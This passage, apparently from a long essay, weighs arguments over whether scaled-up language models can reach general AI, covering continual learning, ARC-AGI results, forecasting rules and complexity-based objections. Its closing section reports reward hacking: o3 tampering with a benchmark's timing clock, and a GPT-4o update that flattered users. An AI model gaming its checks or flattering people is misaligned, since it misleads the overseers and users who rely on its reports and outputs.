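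A fair test has to give people and machines a task neither has practised. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He calls this speed of learning one of the key differences between people and current AI. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, during 2027. To compare how quickly AI and people learn, the tester would have to count the hours of play as well as the wins.

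### Learning on the job

A new teacher starts in September with a degree, a folder of lesson plans and no experience of these thirty children. In the second week she asks whether everyone has understood, and the class says yes, but their exercise books show that they haven't. By half-term she has stopped asking that question and sets a quick problem instead. She has also noticed that the boy who draws in his margins will answer only if she asks someone else first. By December she does both without thinking, and if a colleague asked what she had learned that term, she might leave out half of it.

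People keep learning as they work, an ability called continual learning. A language model doing a teacher's job would have the same parameters in December as in September, and more notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and makes a mistake. You send her away, write down what went wrong and give the page to the next student, who has also never played. Even the best instructions would not get a beginner to play well at the first attempt.

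He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. They picked up his preferences during a session and lost them at the end. Programs that summarise long sessions to save space didn't solve this, because the summary would record a decision but not the reason for it, and the model would later reverse the decision. A note to "ask him second" has the same weakness, because if the boy changes seats or his friend leaves the school, the model needs the reason that asking him second worked.

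The obvious remedy, to keep training the model on what happens each day, risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on a new task tends to lose an earlier skill. The network usually has room for both skills, since, as *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out, it can typically do both tasks well if it trains on them together. A developer could therefore mix old material with the new, but would have to do so again for every class the model taught. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he helped to develop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can go on learning. But he is also raising hopes for his own company, and the claim needs to be demonstrated on a large language model.

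Byrnes raises a deeper objection in the discussion under his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a developer trains a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then gives it the textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Each idea in the subject depends on others. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which itself depends on earlier ideas. The model processes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how many new ideas it can build on one another. At the next token it starts again with the same parameters, so it understands the textbook no better than before. Its own notes don't help, because it hasn't learned to understand those either. A student would need weeks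 with the same books, but she could learn the subject because her brain would change as she read.

A reader named Alex replied that notes can do more than this. When a model writes down a conclusion, its first layer can use the result of all its layers at the next step, so the chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit it and to notice when one has failed, though Alex agrees that current models are bad at this. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the teacher's case may be easier because what she learns about her class builds on ideas that are common in the training text. The model already has the concept of a shy child and lacks only the facts about the one in her class, which fit into notes much better than a new branch of mathematics does.

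A class that meets for 25 hours a week over a 14-week term, with 2,000 words spoken each hour, would produce a transcript of 700,000 words, or somewhat over 900,000 tokens. A model that can take in a million tokens could just about hold the whole term, though not the year, and the transcript would leave out everything the teacher saw. In February 2026 Amodei suggested that a model's learning from the text in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he thought the difference from human learning was a puzzle that probably didn't matter. The same month Sakana AI, a Japanese company, showed an intermediate method, in which a second network turns a document into a small change to a model's parameters almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning,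 and it's unclear how many such changes a model could absorb.

A school could test this by giving a system a class in September and saving a copy of it on the first day. In December, the current system, the September copy, and the September copy with the term's notes would each teach the same lesson to comparable groups from that class. If the current system does better than the copy without notes, it has learned something. If the copy with notes does as well as the current system, then the notes are enough and Patel's saxophone analogy doesn't apply. The school should then compare the system's improvement with that of a human teacher in her first term.

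### Predicting what an action will do

A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to the system's own actions. A system with a world model can plan by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the best. The new teacher does this when she considers telling the boy off, imagines how he would react and decides to wait until break.

The Othello experiment showed that language models can form something like a world model from text alone. But LeCun argues that most of what people know about the world was never in the text. For example, a cup falls when pushed off a table, but nobody writes that down each time it happens. Video contains this knowledge but is hard to learn from in the same way, because a network can't assign a probability to every possible next image, and most of the detail, such as the flicker of leaves, is unpredictable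 and useless. LeCun proposes having the network predict a summary of what comes next and ignore the rest. Bouchard also considers learning from video an unsolved research problem that more data and computing won't fix.

More text would still mostly record what people did and what followed, whereas planning requires knowing what would have followed if they had done something else. A model could learn from lesson transcripts that calm teachers have calm classes without learning which causes the other. Reinforcement learning helps because the model acts and sees the result, but it needs somewhere to practise. Developers can build unlimited practice for programming. For robots, they have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. According to Patel, this still isn't enough for complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within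 hours.

Researchers could test a system for a social world model by showing it a recording of a lesson up to the point where the teacher has to respond, and asking what each of two responses would lead to. The teacher would then use one of the two, chosen by coin toss. Over a few hundred lessons, researchers could see whether the system predicts the effects of choices or merely continues the lesson in the most familiar way. Such tests would have been hard to arrange in September 2026, but a well-known test of this kind already existed for simpler worlds.

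### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. In one puzzle, the change fills the insides of green outlines with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond shapes, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles helps little, and a system that only recombined what it had seen ought to fail.

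Language models failed at these puzzles for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite vastly more training. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* reports that Chollet told Patel ordinary people recruited online got 85%, though Patel doubted that they were average. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the public practice set. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, at 52 cents a puzzle.

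ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. The public version of o3 scored about 3%. Eleven months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning, and the score falls if the player needs more moves than people do. This comes close to Patel's test of an unfamiliar game. People can solve every game, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), while the best model at the launch scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on 3 September.

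The two scores differ because the Foundation ran the same model inside two programs, or harnesses. One harness is the same for every company's model, and the Foundation uses its result, 62.7%, for comparisons. The model scored 99.9% in the other, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. These features determine what the model keeps available as its record of past moves grows. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and the Foundation said it was not claiming Astra is general AI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model, so the September scores may already be out of date.

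Defenders of scaling can draw considerable support from these results. Critics designed the puzzles to expose something language models lack, but each version stayed difficult for the models for less time than the one before: about five years, then eleven months, then less than six months. The model's parameters were also the same with both harnesses, yet better handling of its record of the game raised the score by 37 points. At least within a game, then, good notes can make up for a lot of continual learning that doesn't happen in the parameters.

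Critics may reply that systems beat the first version of the test through reasoning, not larger pretraining. Chollet called o3 a genuine advance and treated it as a new kind of system, which would count as scaling only in the wide sense. Critics can also say that we can't tell from a score how much a system practiced. Once developers know what a test looks like, they can make thousands of similar games and train on them, and by Chollet's definition a system that needed all that practice is less intelligent than its score suggests. The score would be stronger evidence if the developer disclosed how it trained the system or if the next test took an entirely new form. The games also have fixed rules and quick results, whereas the teacher gets no score after each sentence and her class changes while she is learning about it.

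Language models now seem able to work out an unfamiliar rule. Critics can still question how much practice the models need beforehand and whether what they learn lasts beyond the game.

### What researchers said in 2025

Critics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 in a report by its panel on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI.

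The survey shows that doubt was common among researchers, which matters because company leaders speak so confidently. It's weaker evidence about language models today. The question was about "current AI approaches", though people often retell the result as a judgment on language models. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether the phrase included reasoning models, which were then only months old. A researcher who thought one small addition was missing would have given the same answer as one who thought the whole approach hopeless. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026 and ARC-AGI-2 and 3, and academics had less access to the largest systems than company staff did.

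### How far off a new paradigm might be

Suppose that the critics are right and general AI needs an invention as large as the transformer, the network design from 2017 that language models use. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this needn't take long. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If $t$ years have passed since the last such invention, a common version of the rule gives the chance of another within $x$ years as

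$$P = \frac{x}{t+x}$$

Nine years have passed since the transformer was invented, so the chance of an equally important invention within the next three years is 3/(9+3), or 25%. The chance reaches 50% after nine years and 75% after 27. Alexander applies the same calculation to deep learning, the revival of many-layered networks that he dates to 2010. Sixteen years have passed since then, so the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He says that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should therefore allow a one-in-four chance that someone will find the missing idea in three to five years.

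We can test the rule on his own list of landmarks. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. An observer applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have given the next landmark a 25% chance of arriving by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. Under the rule, a wait until at least 2010 had about a 21% chance, so this one case doesn't refute it, but the forecast would have been little help to anyone planning by it.

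The answer also depends a lot on the starting landmark. Alexander also lists step-by-step reasoning, which dates from 2024. The 25% point is eight months away if an idea of that size is enough, but 23 years away if general AI needs something as basic as the neural network, which is about 70 years old. The rule also predicts only that some invention of a certain size will arrive, and that invention may not be the one that supplies continual learning. If two separate inventions are needed, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%, assuming they are independent.

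Alexander thinks that the rule, if anything, overstates the wait, because AI has far more researchers than before and companies already own the computers they need to try new ideas. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up. He also says that companies won't risk a new paradigm while the current one is still improving, but will look for one as soon as progress stalls. But models could keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years while still being unable to learn on the job, in which case no stall would prompt a search. Companies might search anyway, because an assistant that could learn its employer's business would be worth a lot of money.

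He is less optimistic than his title suggests. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He thinks it could take longer partly because memory and continual learning might be a bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads" can't get around.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel did much to popularize the objection that language models lack continual learning. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands what the channel's audience likes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still expected general AI in "the next decade or two".

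On 13 November 2026 he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Eleven days later he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." But he changed his mind about who will find the missing ability, and now thinks it could be automated AI researchers. The mathematics of 2026 convinced him that models can make discoveries wherever results are easy to check, by being persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks AI research is that kind of work, because a new training method either lowers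 the loss or doesn't, and the field has rarely needed deep theory. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. If automated researchers can fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, he expects them to solve continual learning along the way.

His change of view is therefore not evidence that the gap has closed, and a reader can accept everything he wrote in 2025 about the saxophone and still agree with his new date. Many others revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction, but that much of the movement was people catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months.

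One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that he had skipped the hardest part, turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. He answered with a list of such measures, including the loss on unseen text and how fast a model masters a new game. All of these give results quickly, but a researcher who wants to know whether a system learns over a school term has to wait a whole term for each attempt. Simulated classrooms could shorten the wait, if the simulated children were realistic enough.

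## The case that human tasks are too complex to be learned from data

LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes would all change the design of today's systems. Some sceptics think no design would help, because what people do is too complex for any machine to learn from data. One argument for this view is a mathematical proof, another is based on the physics of complex systems, and the oldest is based on skills that nobody can put into words.

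One moment in a lesson can test all of them. The teacher asks her class to add three quarters and one sixth. A girl says "four tenths", because she has added the tops and then the bottoms, and someone at the back laughs. The boy who draws in his margins looks up. The teacher has about two seconds to respond. She says that lots of people add fractions that way, and asks who can draw three quarters on the board.

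### A proof about learning from examples

The mathematical version comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that a program could in principle behave like a person. They deny that anyone could find it:

1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer has to find a program that behaves like people, using examples of what people do in different situations.
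2. This search is computationally intractable.
3. Nobody can complete an intractable search once the situations are as complex as real ones.
4. So nobody will build human-like AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Suppose a situation takes $n$ binary digits to describe. With 120 digits, a method that needs $n^3$ steps finishes after 1.7 million steps, which a laptop does in an instant. A method that needs $2^n$ steps would take about 42 billion years on a computer that does a billion billion steps per second. With 60 digits, the same computer would need about one second. Faster machines therefore help very little with problems that require such a method.

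Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She draws as many examples as she likes from a source $\mathcal{D}$, each consisting of a situation $s$ and something a person did in it. She then has to produce a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

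$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that people might show in situation $s$. If there are 1,000 possible replies to the girl and a teacher might give 50 of them, a random choice is human-like 5% of the time. The standard for Ingenia's program is deliberately low, so that failing to meet it would be a serious failure. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as the length $n of the situation grows, though no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

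The proof compares her task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of $n$ binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases are almost as different as possible.

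Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. She would repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program did clearly better than chance, the puzzle must contain a pattern, because no short program can do so without one. If it didn't, there must be no pattern, because her method would have found one. She would have solved an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so her method can't exist.

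The proof assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP and a close relative). Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, calls these assumptions widely believed but unproven. If they hold, no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, even when a short program fits the source perfectly.

The argument fails at the word "every". Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that $\mathcal{D}$ starts out as a record of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be almost anything. The paper's appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". Since the mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from people, one could replace human behaviour with labelled photographs and "prove" that no network can learn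 to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Networks have done that since 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A teacher's replies depend on the student's mistake, a laugh and what the class did last week, and they follow the grammar of a language. A teacher who instead chose her replies by applying a secret code to the student's words would be impossible to imitate, but nobody has shown that behaviour as structured as real teaching is among the cases that are hard to learn. To repair the proof that human tasks are too complex to be learned from data, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, then show that it stays hard to learn for methods that start with suitable assumptions about it.

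Van Rooij and colleagues partly answer this objection in their paper, where they say that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because a real engineer has worse data and a stricter target than Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's task easier in those respects but may have made it much harder by requiring her method to cope with arbitrary sources. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij also stresses that a computer must be able to sample the source quickly. But that condition still allows secret codes. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language studies, reported a talk in which van Rooij stated the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy thinks such assumptions might make the problem solvable.

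The standard is so low that we can also check Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that present systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". They say their result covers language as well as thought in general, and for written language the claim is wrong. Any text is a record of human behaviour, in which the words so far are the situation and the next token is what the writer did. By the Chinchilla formula, a model of Chinchilla's size typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time.

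They could correctly reply that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow longer, so success at one length doesn't contradict it. But then the theorem also doesn't predict failure at the lengths that matter in a classroom. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this objection to all such arguments, since complexity theory mostly describes how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without bound.

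Children are another difficulty for the proof. Ingenia may use any method, including one that copies how children learn, and children do come to behave like the people around them. If human behaviour were intractable to learn, they should fail too. A defender of the proof could reply that children inherit brains that already suit the task. But then the right starting assumptions make the task feasible, and whether engineers can find such assumptions remains open.

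Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures that use language is an intractable problem, then evolution's success means that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A defender of the theorem can fairly answer that evolution had no target to match, since whatever it produced would have counted as human behaviour. Children are harder to explain because they do have to match their elders.

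Even if the theorem were sound, it would apply only to imitating human behaviour. A system might fail Ingenia's test because it taught fractions well but in a way no human teacher would, and proving the Riemann hypothesis is not typical human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that performance "cannot scale up" and that rigorous tests would keep exposing systems that look human. Performance has scaled up a great deal since 2024. The second prediction has held up better, since models still need vastly more text than a child does, but it is difficult to refute because they treat any apparent likeness as a sign that the tests were not rigorous enough. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AI by machine learning, which the proof would not show even if it were sound.

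A more modest argument from complexity remains. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* compares language models to a slow method of sorting lists, which needs roughly $N^2$ steps for $N$ items. This method can sort a million items, so sceptics who say it never will are wrong, but it takes about a trillion steps, while a good method needs only about 20 million. Similarly, a model that mostly stores responses to familiar situations can handle any given situation if its developer pays for enough storage and training, but it becomes too expensive long before it can handle all of them. This is an argument about efficiency, like Patel's about sample efficiency, and measurements can settle it.

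### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate and defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition came out in 2025. Their conclusion is stronger than van Rooij's, because they say that no machine will ever have general intelligence:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
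2. Human intelligence, and the social world in which people use it, are complex systems.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system, either by writing equations or by training a network.
4. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

They call a system complex if its parts depend on each other, its behaviour depends on context, energy keeps flowing through it, and the set of states it can be in changes over time. A class of thirty children meets this definition, and so does each child. A jet engine has many parts, but it is only complicated, and engineers can describe it with equations.

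The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a £100 stake has typically shrunk to 52p, while the average across all possible outcomes is over £13,000.

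Machine learning relies on a system meeting the same mixture of situations in use as in training. If the world keeps producing situations from outside that mixture, a low error in training doesn't guarantee that the system will perform well in use. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life always produces such situations. In teaching, for example, a particular girl's laugh may follow a quarrel from the week before, and that exact sequence occurs in no other lesson, past or future.

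People who make this case have a reasonable answer to the claim that a big enough network can represent anything. The theorems behind that claim prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and they apply to fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs. Another argument is that a computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical object. They agree that it is physical, but say that nobody could measure the state of its roughly $10^{26}$ particles. These replies show that existing proofs of possibility fall short, but not that learning human tasks from data is impossible.

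The argument's weak point is the assumption in premise 3 that acting well in a system requires an adequate model of it. Peters's gamble suggests otherwise. Nobody can predict the next round, but a player who stakes only a quarter of her money each time typically gains about 0.6% a round instead of losing 5%. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example is much simpler than real complex systems, because its rule never changes. Turbulent air is closer to what they have in mind, but autopilots fly through it by continually correcting the aircraft, without predicting each gust.

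The teacher works in a similar way. She can't predict how the laugh will affect the girl, so she says something that is safe whether the girl is upset or not, then watches her face and adjusts. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain responds adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But if a brain can manage without a model of the whole classroom, the lack of such a model can't be what stops a machine.

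They could still say that only a whole living organism can respond this way. Their evidence is that illness or drugs that affect part of a brain can impair its performance. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not whether something built differently needs the same ones. At the end of their paper, they say they are confident that learning systems cannot stay reliable as situations keep shifting. Supporting this prediction requires tests more than theorems.

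Landgrebe and Smith make one fairly precise prediction, that machines will fail when they meet "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this has proved wrong. Almost every long conversation contains new sequences, and the proofs of 2026 can't have been in the training text, because nobody had found them. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also count against the prediction, though less clearly, because the model may have been trained on similar games. Landgrebe and Smith published their paper on 9 October, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but they discuss programming tests and leaderboards rather than that result. Their best defence would be that mathematics has fixed rules and so isn't a complex system in their sense. This would save their argument about classrooms, but not the prediction as they wrote it.

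Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they question test scores. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code that models are less likely to have seen, they scored about 23% when it was new. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the second set is also harder, and that flawed tests don't show that an ability is missing. In 2021, they claimed that AI models can't emulate dialogue because the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Since ChatGPT appeared, models have kept up conversations on almost any subject for hours. Anyone defending the 2021 claim would have to mean something more by "emulate", such as wanting something from the conversation.

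### Skills that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built an attack on AI from similar observations, arguing that experts respond to a situation through a trained body and a sense of what matters, without consulting rules. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science, renewed the argument in 2020. In his view computers won't acquire human-like intelligence as long as they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. In outline:

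1. Much skilled work, especially with people, depends on knowledge that the skilled person can't put into words.
2. A computer can get a skill only from written rules or from recorded data.
3. This knowledge is in neither.
4. So a computer can't get these skills.

The argument was very strong against programs made of hand-written rules, Dreyfus's first target, and the failure of many such programs supported it. But trained networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without being told how, so Polanyi's own illustration is now a counterexample. Language models also write idiomatic English, though nobody has managed to write down all of its rules. A network can learn a skill that nobody has made explicit, provided that the skill leaves enough traces in what people do.

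Defenders of the argument now rely on that last condition. Landgrebe and Smith say that practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, is out of reach because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". This is largely right about teaching for present systems. A transcript might include the girl's answer, but it probably wouldn't include the laugh, and it certainly wouldn't include the boy looking up. It also wouldn't include whatever the teacher noticed in the girl's voice that made her reassure the girl instead of correcting her.

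"Could ever" is a much stronger claim, and they offer little support for it. Cameras and microphones could capture the laugh, the look and the voice. Parents might object, with good reason, but that wouldn't make the recording technically impossible. One test would be to stop such a recording just after the laugh and ask experienced teachers, who have read a page of notes on the class, what they would do next. If their choices are about as good as those of the teacher in the room, the recording and the notes contain most of what she used. If their choices are much worse, something important is missing, perhaps the months she has spent with these children.

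A machine can also learn a skill by practising it, rather than from recordings of other people. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go without studying any human games, by playing millions of games against itself. But a machine can't practise on millions of embarrassed girls, and a simulated girl would help only if her makers already knew how a real one reacts.

The economist Arnold Kling argues in *Beyond Language Models* that language models have mastered the digital realm, but that the physical realm is more complex and the social realm more complex still, because culture changes so fast. He places education in the social realm, and points to the effort that Alpha School, which teaches with AI software, puts into motivating its pupils. He also thinks people decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. If he is right, the same sentence about adding fractions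 might comfort the girl when her teacher says it and do nothing for her when it appears on a screen, however well the machine had learned to choose it.

Unlike Polanyi's objection, this last one is about who is speaking, which no amount of data would change. It may not hold, since children might come to trust a machine that had been right and kind to them for a year. One reader of Kling's essay replied that few teachers use the motivational techniques that research supports, and that AI could apply them consistently. Kling only doubts that "genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand". He gives no date and names no task that models will fail, so nothing models have done so far clearly counts for or against his view.

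## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to whole jobs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that test scores are a poor guide to how useful AI will be in a job. Unlike the sceptics discussed so far, who doubt that machines can acquire some ability, they raise an objection that would hold even if models passed every test.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" because it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but only after people had spent decades finding uses for them. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan's slides on the paper distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products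 on it, such as an AI code editor, and from the slower process of users adopting those products and changing how they work. Most tests of AI measure only the method.

Exam results can mislead about whether a model can do a job. The American bar exam works tolerably well for people because someone who passes it can usually also question a client and notice that he is leaving something out. A model can pass without being able to do either. Jobs also involve things that no exam tests. For example, a teacher who decides on her own to phone a pupil's mother knows what happened the last two times they met, and she answers for the result, since the mother can complain about her to the head. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AGI is not a milestone" argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects by itself.

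People who expect models to take over whole jobs can answer that a job is a set of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks of each occupation, and employers often split and recombine them, as when a school gives some of the marking to an assistant. A developer can train a model for one task after another. These tasks include finding out what you need to know before you act, which a model could practise on old files and simulated colleagues, and noticing what nobody has asked about. Since skills overlap, each new task should need less training than the last.

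Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, give some support to the view that models don't need separate training for every skill. If they did, one would expect sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time. The researchers collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of models' work on more than 6,000 text tasks from O*NET, and found mostly steady improvement across tasks. The average failure rate on tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours was halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so two more years at that pace would remove roughly 35% to 44% of the failures. The study included only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so it doesn't cover work such as supervising a playground.

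Whether a developer really can train for each task in turn depends on where the score comes from.

### From a proof to a school year

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts two. Each accepted attempt scores 1, and each rejected attempt scores 0, even if it looks convincing, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the training program then makes the steps of the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average, and the steps of the six failures less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which they fall short.

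Tests score a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. Suppose a program should put class lists in alphabetical order, and its tests use five lists. It would pass with the same score whether it sorted the lists or recognised those five and printed the expected answers. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on speeding up programs in 2025, the model sometimes tampered with the clock that timed them.

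Tests also miss much of what matters to a program's maintainers, who decide whether to merge pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without being told which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR expressed each model's result as a share of that 68%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

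METR doesn't take this as a limit on ability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study also makes an earlier result less surprising. In 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

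Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. A programmer who produces almost three times as much code still has to decide what to build, review the code and find people who want the result.

No test can mark an essay, so developers often start from human preferences. A rater reads two essays on the same subject and picks one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each essay a number $r$, such that the chance of a rater preferring essay A to essay B is

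$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If essay A scores one point more than essay B, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of essays that no person will read. But it has learned what persuaded the raters, who may have been reading quickly and may have liked length, confidence and agreement with their own opinions. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, including writing that exploits these weaknesses.

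Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

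A written rubric makes it harder for an answer to score well through flattery. An expert lists what a good answer contains and assigns points, say three for meeting the best counterargument and one for defining the terms, and a language model checks the answer for each item. This suits medical advice, where doctors can largely agree on what a patient needs to hear. It suits essays less well, because an essay can earn every point and still be dull.

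The developer can also let a model judge the whole piece of work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, tried this on freelance projects. The group tuned an AI judge until its verdicts on older models matched those of people, then applied it to newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

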